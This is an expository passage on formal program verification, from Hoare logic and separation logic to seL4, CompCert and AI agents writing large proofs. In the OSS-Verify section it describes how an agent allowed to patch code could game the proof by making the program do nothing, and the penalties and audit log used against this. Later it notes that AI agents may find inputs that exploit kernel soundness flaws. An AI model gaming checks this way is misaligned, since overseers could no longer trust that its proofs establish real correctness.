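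Programs with arrays need statements about every element. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a function that scans a list and keeps a bound at least as large as every element so far. To prove that the pass for position i preserves this invariant, the solver assumes that some position j₀, no later than i, holds an element above the new bound. If j₀ comes before i, the old invariant implies that its element is no larger than the old bound, which is no larger than the new one. If j₀ is i, the function has just compared that element with the bound and raised the bound if necessary. Both cases contradict the assumption. The difficult step is applying the old invariant to j₀ in particular, because a statement about all positions has infinitely many instances. Solvers choose instances by matching patterns against expressions already in the formula. The paper's simplified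 query has fewer than thirty lines, but the real one has about 6,000 because Verus adds general facts about lists and other standard constructs.

### Contracts

Tools rely on *contracts*. A procedure's contract is its precondition and postcondition. The tool proves once that the procedure's body meets its contract. At each call, it proves the precondition for the actual arguments and then assumes the postcondition, without looking at the body. If the generator instead inserted the procedure's code at every call, the formulas for a large program would be unmanageable.

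Suppose the division program is a procedure called `divide`, and a clock program calls `divide(t, 60)` to convert t minutes into h hours and m minutes. The tool must prove that t ≥ 0 and 60 > 0. It may then assume that t = h × 60 + m and 0 ≤ m < 60, which shows that m fits in a two-digit display. These formulas are linear because 60 is a constant, so only the proof of `divide` has to handle the difficult product of two variables.

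A programmer can later replace the repeated subtraction with a faster method and redo only the proof of `divide`. The disadvantage is that a caller's proof cannot use facts about the body that the contract omits. If the postcondition of `divide` left out r < y, the proof about the clock's display would fail even though the clock worked.

Mistakes in a contract can also make the callers' proofs worthless. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The procedure `Find` is supposed to search part of a list, and its postcondition places the returned index strictly between the two ends of that part. When the second end is one more than the first, no index satisfies the postcondition. `Find` has no body yet, so the verifier assumes the contract holds. If a caller passes such ends, the verifier is assuming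 a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Trying to verify a body for `Find` would have exposed the mistake.

### Pointers and separation logic

Callers also depend on what a procedure leaves unchanged. A tool can determine this for ordinary variables by checking which names the body assigns to. That check is not enough when the procedure uses pointers, because an assignment through one name can change the value read through another name for the same memory location. Hoare's assignment axiom fails for the same reason.

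Let a and b be pointers, and write [a] for the number stored at address a. Here is a triple that looks true:

{[a] = 5 and [b] = 5} [a] := 6 {[a] = 6 and [b] = 5}

The triple is false when a and b are the same address, because [b] then becomes 6 as well. Adding a ≠ b to the precondition fixes this example, but the approach does not scale. Ensuring that ten pointers are all different takes 45 such inequalities, and a procedure that updates a linked list would need a contract that rules out overlap with every other structure in the program.

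John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and their colleagues developed *separation logic* around 2000 to solve this problem. Its assertions describe pieces of memory. For example, a ↦ 5 describes a piece with exactly one cell, at address a, which contains 5. The *separating conjunction* P * R is true of a piece of memory if it can be divided into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and R of the other. The assertion a ↦ 5 * b ↦ 5 therefore describes two cells and implies a ≠ b, while a ↦ 5 * a ↦ 5 is never true, because the same cell cannot be in both parts.

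The **frame rule** uses this conjunction to extend a proof about a small piece of memory to a larger one:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

C must not assign to any variable that occurs in R. In the two-cell example, the command needs only the cell at a, so we first prove {a ↦ 5} [a] := 6 {a ↦ 6}. Taking b ↦ 5 as R then gives

{a ↦ 5 * b ↦ 5} [a] := 6 {a ↦ 6 * b ↦ 5}

with no separate argument about b. R could just as well describe a million cells.

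It is safe to add R without looking at C again because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that C never accesses a cell outside the memory that P describes, apart from cells that C itself allocates. For example, if C were "[a] := 6; [b] := 6", with a and b different, then starting from a ↦ 5 alone it would try to write to a cell that P does not include. No triple with that precondition would be true, so the frame rule would have nothing to extend. With an ordinary "and" instead of *, the rule would be unsound, because it would prove the false triple about [a] and [b] above.

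Separation logic lets a procedure's contract describe only the memory that the procedure uses. Proof assistants have libraries for it, such as Iris for Rocq. Some automatic tools get a similar effect by other means. In Dafny, a contract lists the objects that a procedure may modify. Verus uses the Rust compiler's restrictions on how different parts of a program share and change memory. *Verus* (2023) describes proofs in which the same rules apply to permissions to use memory cells, so a proof cannot copy a permission and use it twice. Zhou and colleagues mention a storage system whose developers switched from Dafny's standard method to restrictions of this kind and found that the solver answered queries faster.

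### Automatic tools and proof assistants

Dafny, Why3, SPARK (for a subset of Ada) and Verus all use an SMT solver to check annotated programs. The user writes contracts and invariants, runs the tool and adds more annotations where the proof fails. In *proof assistants* such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, the user builds the proof with commands called tactics, each of which simplifies the current goal or splits it into smaller ones. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step of the finished proof. Proof assistants can handle theorems well beyond what an SMT solver can prove, but the user has to supply more of the argument.

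Automatic tools are designed to reply quickly because the programmer usually waits for the answer. Most of the projects that Zhou and colleagues studied gave the solver less than 30 seconds per query. Many queries need far less time. Shah and colleagues tested Sundance, their own small solver, on 4,086 Verus queries not used in its development. It solved 75.4% within one second and 90.2% within a minute. Z3 solved 99.8% within a minute, but the comparison favours Z3 because programmers had already adjusted the projects until it could prove their queries.

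Proof assistants can be slow even when software generates all the proof steps. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers described a test program that repeats the same two assignments many times. With Lean's standard tactics, the proof time grew faster than the program's length. They wrote a new framework to fix this and moved Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean, onto it. According to their preliminary figures, Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny and is now faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

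### Small edits that break proofs

Renaming a variable can make an automatic proof fail, even though the program still does the same thing. The new name may change the order in which the solver tries things, and with a formula of thousands of lines, this can turn a two-second search into one that never finishes. Zhou and colleagues took 17,043 queries from six verified projects and made variants of each by renaming symbols, reordering assertions and changing the solver's random seed. They called a query unstable if, roughly, the solver could prove some of its variants within a minute, but fewer than 95% of them. The newest solver version in the study was unstable on 2.6% of the queries, and on 5.0% in the worst project. At 2.6%, a project with 5,000 queries would have 130 proofs that an irrelevant edit might break.

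In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to facts that the proof does not need. In *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), supplying more background facts slightly increased instability in most of the four Verus projects tested, although Verus programs tend to be more stable than those of similar tools. The difficulty of a query may also matter. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) found that solving times vary more, relative to their average, for harder queries. Their queries came from other kinds of program analysis and a solver competition, so the result may not apply to tools like Dafny.

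A new solver version can break proofs of unchanged code. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs failed in its standard library, its tests and six other projects. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a similar problem with SPARK, which his company AdaCore develops. The latest prover could no longer verify memory-handling code that he had proved seven years earlier. He expected the repair to take several days and gave the job to an AI agent.

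Leonardo de Moura, who co-created Z3, started Lean in 2013 partly because SMT proofs of whole programs had turned out to be too brittle. Proofs in proof assistants can be brittle too. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, gives the example of a Rocq tactic that names assumptions automatically. A small change to a theorem can change the names, and later steps that refer to the old ones then fail. Library updates also break proofs. These failures are usually easier to trace than a solver's timeout because they occur at a particular step. Once a proof is complete, the proof assistant's kernel can recheck it without searching.

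### What the user has to trust

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold but that the proof does not establish. For the automatic tools, it normally includes the generator and the solver. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, another leading solver. Both solvers can produce a proof along with the answer "unsat", but program verifiers do not check these proofs.

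Z3 solves fewer queries when it has to produce proofs. On 11,674 queries from Dafny projects, it solved 98.0% within a minute without producing proofs and only 66.5% when producing them. Sundance, a solver with 13,612 lines of code that always produces a proof, solved 73.7% of the same queries. Across all the Sundance experiments, a separate checker confirmed every proof except one, on which it ran out of time. Checking the proofs removes the need to trust the solver, but the generator must still be trusted, because a faulty program can still pass if the generator produces the wrong formula.

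In a proof assistant, users can define what each command of a programming language does and prove Hoare's rules as theorems about that definition. They then no longer need to trust the verification condition generator, because the proof assistant's kernel checks its results. Lean has several independently written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a disagreement between them would reveal an error in at least one. Users must still trust that the definition matches the real language and that the specification expresses the right requirement. Solvers and proof checkers have also had bugs.

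### Failed proofs

A proof can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose the programmer forgets r ≥ 0 in the invariant of the division program. Proving the exit condition then requires deriving 0 ≤ r from x = q × y + r and y > r, and the solver can return the counterexample x = 17, y = 5, q = 4 and r = −3. The program never reaches these values, but they show that the invariant is too weak. If instead the programmer had written `q := q + 2` by mistake, the preservation condition would fail because of a real error in the code. The user has to work out whether the counterexample describes a state that can occur.

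Failed checks often come without a counterexample. When a formula contains statements about all elements of an array, the solver may return "unknown" or run out of time, whether or not the condition is true. Ochem describes the usual response, which is to rerun the failed checks with a longer time limit and add assertions to guide the prover. The tool tries to prove each added assertion separately and can use it to prove what follows. If the assertion fails but everything after it passes, the user knows that the remaining problem is proving the assertion.

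A proof assistant displays the unproved goal and the available assumptions. In the version with the weak invariant, the user would see the goal 0 ≤ r and two assumptions, neither of which gives a lower bound for r. The missing clause is fairly easy to spot in a three-line display. With larger programs, the display can be pages long, and a false goal may look much like one that is true but hard to prove.

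## What has been proved about real software, and at what cost

For decades, people had to write the invariants and most of the proof steps by hand, so few programs of practical importance had a proof of correctness. The two best-known exceptions, an operating system kernel and a compiler, showed that such proofs were possible and how much work they took.

### The seL4 kernel

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Every other program depends on it, so one fault in it can crash or expose the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept small by moving services such as file storage into ordinary programs. A research group in Sydney finished a proof of it in Isabelle in 2009.

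The group proved *functional correctness*, meaning that the C code does only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. For example, the abstract description lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. The C code searches queues in order of priority and takes the first program it finds, which is one of the permitted choices. The group defined when a state of the C program represents a state of the abstract kernel. It then proved for each kernel operation that if the two states match beforehand, they still match afterwards. By induction, they match after any sequence of operations. Like a proof about a loop, this proof needs invariants, such as the condition that no two of the kernel's data structures overlap in memory. The group proved these invariants with Hoare triples.

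*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the seL4 kernel took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify, where a person-year is one person's work for a year. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The Sydney group reported that about nine of the twenty person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. It also reported that testing and everyday use had found 16 defects in the C code, and that the proof then found another 144.

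### CompCert and the random programs

The 2009 proof of seL4 covered its C code. The processor runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code, so a compiler bug can introduce a fault even if the C is correct.

CompCert is a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France proved in Rocq that the compiled program behaves only in ways the source program permits. The theorem's precondition is that the source program never does anything C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If it does, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled program.

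CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each making one kind of change. One pass, for example, replaces a calculation with its result when the result is already known. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and the proofs combine into a theorem about the whole chain. To decide which variables to keep in the processor's few registers, CompCert runs an unproved algorithm and passes its answer to a checker that Leroy's group proved correct. The checker rejects any assignment that would make one variable overwrite another that is still needed, so a bad answer can stop the compilation but cannot produce wrong code.

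According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah, provides unusually good evidence on whether the proof made a practical difference. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables at the end. If the same program prints different checksums when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler has a bug. In three years, the group reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, many in GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

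Csmith found some errors in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. The verified passes had none of the optimisation errors that Csmith had found in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after Leroy's group had fixed the unverified parts, Csmith had run for about six years of processor time without finding a case in which the current version produced wrong code. The testing also checked whether the formal definitions of C and of the processor were close enough to the real ones, which the proof did not cover.

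### A failed proof and a sorting bug

A much smaller project showed that a proof attempt can pay off even when it fails. TimSort is a sorting method that Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. It divides a list into *runs*, stretches that are already in order, and merges them. While it works, it keeps the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged in an array of fixed size. The array can be short because of an intended invariant:

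- each waiting run is longer than the one after it;
- each waiting run is also longer than the next two put together.

The run lengths then grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the last run back to the first, so even a very long list has only a few dozen waiting runs.

In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to use KeY, a verification tool for Java, to prove that Java's version never fails. While attempting the proof, they found that the program does not always preserve the invariant. Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, and the program adds one of length 30. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks only the last three runs, where 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30, and stops merging. But 120 is now less than 80 + 45, which violates the invariant.

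A list that causes enough of these violations produces more waiting runs than the array can hold. De Gouw and colleagues built one with 67,108,864 elements that made Java's sorting routine crash. They also wrote a version that checks further back, and proved that it does not crash this way. Java's developers enlarged the array instead. Three years later, while analysing TimSort's running time, Nicolas Auger and colleagues found that the enlarged array was still too small for some lists.

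### The arrival of AI-written proofs

seL4 and CompCert had few imitators because few organisations could afford so much expert work. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this. Language models often make confident mistakes, which is a serious problem when they write ordinary code because somebody has to find the mistakes. With a proof, the proof assistant's kernel finds them. The model can try again as often as necessary, and nobody has to read the result.

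Several projects in 2026 worked this way. They used *agents*, language models that run tools such as a compiler or proof assistant, read the output and decide what to do next. The largest, OSS-Verify, was a collaboration between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues, who consider the project's specifications too narrow, describe the procedure:

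1. The pipeline takes a library together with a *fuzz harness* that its developers have already written. Fuzzing means running software on huge numbers of more or less random inputs to see whether it crashes, and the harness is the short piece of code that hands each input to the library. All the harnesses came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects.
2. A compiler turns the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a published instruction set. It inserts checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something that C leaves undefined.
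3. Software combines this program with formal definitions of the RISC-V instructions and of the way Linux runs a process, and generates the theorem to prove. No person writes any part of it by hand.
4. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that instead.

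As a triple, the theorem is roughly {the input is smaller than 64 MB} program {the program has ended normally}. This is total correctness, since the program must end. The theorem holds for every memory layout and operating system response that the formal definitions allow. Inputs smaller than 64 MB are far too numerous to test, since their number has more than 150 million digits.

Some harnesses check for more than memory errors. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result, and crash on purpose if the output differs from the input. For such a harness, the same theorem also establishes that the compression is lossless.

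An agent that is allowed to patch the program can easily cheat by making the program do nothing and then proving that it never crashes. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and kept a log of all patches for auditing.

The pipeline produced proofs for 239 harness entry points and exposed hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several that ordinary testing had missed for years. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers rarely find such errors because they mostly use small inputs, which run faster. Another bug was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory.

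A typical proof in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) has about 600,000 lines, and the 180 million lines average about 750,000 per entry point. Nobody could review that much text, but only the theorems, the definitions of the processor and operating system, and the Rocq checker need to be right. The theorems apply to single-threaded RISC-V programs, whereas most people run the same libraries on other processors, often with several threads. A bug in the C source usually affects those versions too, so the bug reports apply more widely than the proofs.

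### The xv6 kernel

OSS-Verify proved similar theorems about many programs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to prove a much more detailed theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching at MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions.

The main example is a user who types `echo hello world`. If there are no errors, the only thing the system can print is "hello world". This claim depends on nearly everything in the kernel. The system has to start up, read the `echo` program from disk, give it memory, run it on one of several processor cores and send its output to the screen, while other cores run other code and devices interrupt at any time. The theorem also covers power cuts. If the user types `echo again > f`, which saves the word "again"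 in a file, and restarts the machine, then searching the file for the letter "a" must print "again".

This is difficult because, between any two steps of one core, another core may change the shared memory, or the disk may write to it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, which extends the separation logic used to keep pointer proofs manageable. In this logic, each part of the proof owns certain pieces of memory, and only the owner may change them. A core that takes a lock gains ownership of the data the lock protects, and gives it up when it releases the lock. The proof can therefore follow one core through its instructions as if that core were running alone, and a general theorem guarantees that the conclusions hold for every possible interleaving.

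The proof is about the exact bytes the compiler produces, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It does depend on an accurate description of the processor. It uses the official formal definition of RISC-V and adds its own models of the shared memory and devices. Work on the proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official RISC-V definition.

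The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Two people working full time for that long would put in less than seven person-months, compared with twenty person-years for seL4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on separation logic libraries and a processor definition that did not exist in 2009. The two theorems also differ. The xv6 theorem extends to the hardware and covers several cores, but it is only a *safety property*, which limits what the system may do without requiring it to do anything. A machine that never printed a character would satisfy it, just as a program that never ends satisfies any partial-correctness triple. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in a simulator to confirm that it does print the words. The theorem also doesn't establish whether one process can learn another's secrets.

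Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the text of their paper.

### Cryptography at Microsoft

Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified Rust code that Microsoft had already deployed, along with some experimental additions. The deployed code included ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Many earlier projects in verified cryptography had generated code from the proof tools, and product engineers distrusted it because they doubted they could maintain it. Ho and colleagues instead automatically translated code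 that programmers had written into Lean, where agents wrote the proofs.

One of their examples, in simplified form, finds the remainder of x divided by 3329 without doing a division:

```
quotient := (x * 1290168) >> 32
x := x - quotient * 3329
```

The operation `>> 32` divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32 ÷ 3329, rounded up, so the first line very nearly divides x by 3329. For x = 5000, the product is 6,450,840,000, or about 1.5 times 2^32, so the quotient is 1 and the result is 5000 − 3329 = 1671.

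The precondition is x < 2 × 3329, and the postcondition is that the final x equals the remainder of the initial x. The theorem also includes the claim that the program never *panics*, Rust's term for stopping with an error. The translation assumes that a number too large for 64 bits causes a panic. The first product would be too large only if x were above about 1.4 × 10^13, and the precondition keeps x below 6658. After Lean steps through the program, three arithmetic goals remain: that the second product fits in 64 bits, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that the result is the right remainder. A tactic proves all three automatically.

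The complete development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. When the project began, verifying one layer of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, implement and verify another whole algorithm, and people then spent a few days reviewing it. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain from these figures because their tools improved along with the agents.

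People still had to concentrate on the specifications. Each one follows the published standard line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two. Since Lean can run the specifications as slow programs, the team tested them on the official examples of correct inputs and outputs. The team also proved mathematical facts that should follow from a correct specification. For instance, ML-KEM has a very small probability of failing to decrypt a message, and the team proved that this probability stays within the standard's bound for the formal version. A mistake in copying the standard could easily have made that proof fail.

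The proofs do not cover timing leaks, where an attacker learns part of a key from how long a calculation takes. The team wrote the Rust code to avoid such leaks, and SymCrypt's developers test the compiled program for them.

### Comparing the costs

The ratio of proof to code is a common measure of the cost of verification, but with AI it has become much less informative.

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Human labour |
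|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | about 20 person-years |
| SymCrypt (Rust parts) | 16,700 | 237,000 | 14 | from six months for one layer to days of review per algorithm |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 | 102 days, two authors |

This measure is a poor guide to cost when agents write the proofs. It would make xv6 ten times as expensive as seL4. A long proof used to take people years to write, but an agent can write a million lines in weeks, and a machine checks them. The SymCrypt figure also includes specifications and supporting libraries. The computing bill for the agents would be a better guide to the remaining cost, and Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things OSS-Verify still has to reduce.

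The projects also don't show how often an agent fails, because researchers choose programs they expect to be able to verify and publish when they succeed. Benchmarks give every system the same fixed set of tasks, so they record failures too. On one benchmark, Vero, AI systems prove a large share of the individual specifications but complete far fewer whole repositories. This is partly because a repository is complete only when all its specifications are proved. A system that proved 90% of specifications, independently of one another, would finish only about 12% of repositories with twenty specifications each. The difficult specifications probably cluster in the same repositories, which would raise that figure. Even one unproved part, though, may contain a fault that affects the rest of the program.

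Theorem's *lf-lean* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that verified programming appears to be catching up with ordinary programming. The company compared its own evaluation of AI-written proofs with the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete. Theorem builds verification tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the OSS-Verify and xv6 results also support it.

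### Where the specifications came from

In each of these projects, somebody could write down what the software was supposed to do. Leroy's group had the C language standard and the processor's manual to formalise, and Ho and colleagues had the published cryptographic standards. De Gouw and colleagues needed to specify only that sorting a list should not crash. OSS-Verify could generate its theorems automatically because "never crashes" means the same thing for a compression library and an image decoder. The seL4 group had no existing document to formalise, so it had to write its own description of the kernel, of roughly 5,000 lines, more than half the length of the C code.

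Metz says in *Cyber Defence* that writing the specification has to come before any AI can verify an application. It also takes up a growing share of the work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied its system AlphaProof Code to libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal, and the researchers said that most of the effort had gone into the specifications.

An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of how much a written specification helps in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four software projects with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. In one method, the model tried to prove informally, without a proof assistant, that the code was correct, and looked for the step where the proof failed. It found 8 bugs when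 it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Agents that only reviewed the code found 11 bugs without the rule and 20 with it. Recent Claude models remembered many of the older bugs from training, but that would have helped with or without the rule. The improvement probably overstates the value of a specification in general, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke and could supply exactly that one.

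## How proved software still fails

Software with a valid proof can still crash, leak a secret key or give wrong answers. The proof shows only that a mathematical description of the program and its machine meets a written specification. The specification may omit a requirement, the real machine may differ from the description, or the tools that accepted the proof may be faulty. Whoever runs the prover can also tell it to skip a check.

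### Specifications that miss the fault

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK at the German company secunet. The prover accepted all 49,280 verification conditions, but for the network protocols and the post-quantum methods, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array.

One of the programs implements SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote computer. The two computers first agree on a shared secret K and compute H, a short digest of their opening exchange. Each then derives several keys by hashing K, H, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier, in that order. The agent put X before H. Every verification condition passed, and the opening exchange worked because it uses H but none of the derived keys. The error appeared only when the program connected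 to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted packet was wrong. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the error, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

To catch this error, a specification must state the order of the four fields. But the formula is so short that writing the specification is nearly the same task as writing the code, and an agent that misreads the standard can make the same mistake in both.

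The agent's program for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, had a similar fault. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the larger ones pack more bits of the message into each number. The agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is correct only for the smallest size. The program passed the official test values for that size, and only the values for larger sizes exposed the fault.

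A specification can also be correct but cover too little. OSS-Verify proved that a library never crashes when its fuzz harness calls it, so each theorem covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate the gap with a small made-up library that opens a stream of bytes, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the requested number of bytes with the stream's total length.

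Suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, leaving 24, and then asks for 40 more. The function compares the request with the total length, 64, so it copies all 40 bytes, and the last 16 come from memory past the end of the stream. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the remaining length equals the total length, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid. A contract for the read function itself would have had to hold at every position in the stream, and the proof would have failed.

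Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with *verification harnesses*, which treat the input as a list of library functions to call. The harness tracks whether a stream is open and skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash from such a call would be the calling program's fault. A proof about the harness covers every program that follows those rules. AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 libraries, and Lim and colleagues checked them by hand.

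These theorems are harder to prove because a verification harness allows call sequences of any length, with data that persists from one call to the next, whereas a fuzz harness follows one fixed sequence. The prover therefore needs an invariant for the library's whole internal state. Lim and colleagues published the harnesses as open challenges for other groups.

### Machines that differ from the description

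Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* (1986) used a loop invariant to argue that a version of it was correct. In 2006, Joshua Bloch of Google reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and that his own version for Java had contained the same one for about nine years. The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

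```
mid := (low + high) / 2
```

Bentley's argument for binary search is valid for integers of unlimited size, but Java's standard integers only go up to 2,147,483,647. In a very large list, `low` might be 1,000,000,000 and `high` 1,400,000,000. Their sum wraps round to −1,894,967,296, and half of that is −947,483,648, which is not a position in any list. The fault only occurs in lists of more than about a billion elements, which hardly anyone had in 1986. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` gives the same middle without the large sum. SPARK requires a proof that each addition cannot overflow, so an attempt to prove the code in SPARK would have failed at the faulty line.

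Networks and disks are harder to describe than integers. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In such systems, several computers cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same database. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. In one system, a packet that arrived twice could violate a guarantee, because the proof assumed that the network never duplicates packets.

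Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, which handle the difficult problem of keeping the computers consistent when some fail. The errors that random testing found in CompCert were also in its unverified parts. This pattern makes it easier to decide what to test. Fonseca's group built tests aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

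A state in Hoare logic usually contains the values of the variables but not how long the program took to reach them. Two programs that compute the same values at different speeds therefore satisfy the same triples. An attacker can exploit differences in running time. In *KyberSlash* (2024), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied implementations of Kyber (the method that became ML-KEM) that divided secret numbers by 3329. Some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. By measuring these differences on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer, they recovered secret keys within minutes or hours. Cryptographic programs therefore often replace the division with a multiplication and a shift, as Microsoft's ML-KEM code does.

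Proofs about timing are possible, but they have to compare two runs. A typical theorem is that runs with different secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. Such a proof still assumes that certain machine instructions take a fixed time, which can be false for division. Philipp used two testing tools to look for timing leaks and accepted the agents' work only if it passed both, since the prover gave the agents no feedback on speed.

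### Faults in the trusted base

A proof rests partly on assumptions about the tools. For the SPARK collection, the trusted base includes the compiler, which nobody has verified, and the code that fetches random numbers from the operating system. For a program written and proved in Lean, it includes Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory while the program runs.

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to a Claude agent with fuzzing tools. The agent found no memory errors in the compression code in about 105 million runs.

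The agent found a memory error in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to write far more into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with an enormous stated data size triggered this. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April, after which the program stops with an out-of-memory error instead. The agent also found that the part of the library that reads ZIP headers, about which the earlier agents had proved nothing, accepted absurd sizes and ran out of memory.

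The runtime fault affected programs but no theorems. A fault in the kernel is more serious, because the kernel is the part of Lean that checks proofs. On 25 July 2026, a Lean proof appeared online that the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, is false. The conjecture says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1 eventually gives 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that another programmer traced the result three days later to a missing check in the kernel, which made it possible to prove anything, including 0 = 1. Leonardo de Moura submitted a fix the same day.

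Independent checkers are supposed to catch errors of this kind, but here two of them accepted the same false theorem. Someone writing a proof in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger the flaw by accident, because exploiting it took a carefully constructed input. An AI agent that searches for any text the kernel will accept is more likely to find such an input, and de Moura expects more cases like this because AI systems are good at finding these flaws.

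A user can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. For long calculations, Lean lets the user run compiled code and accept the result instead of having the kernel work through each step. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function for extracting part of a text, where the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition. When the part started at an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole original. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. Trail of Bits used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof also relied on the compiler. Lean lists the compiled calculation as an extra axiom whenever a theorem depends on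 it, so a reader can find this reliance by asking for the list of axioms.

### The dispute over Cryspen's proofs

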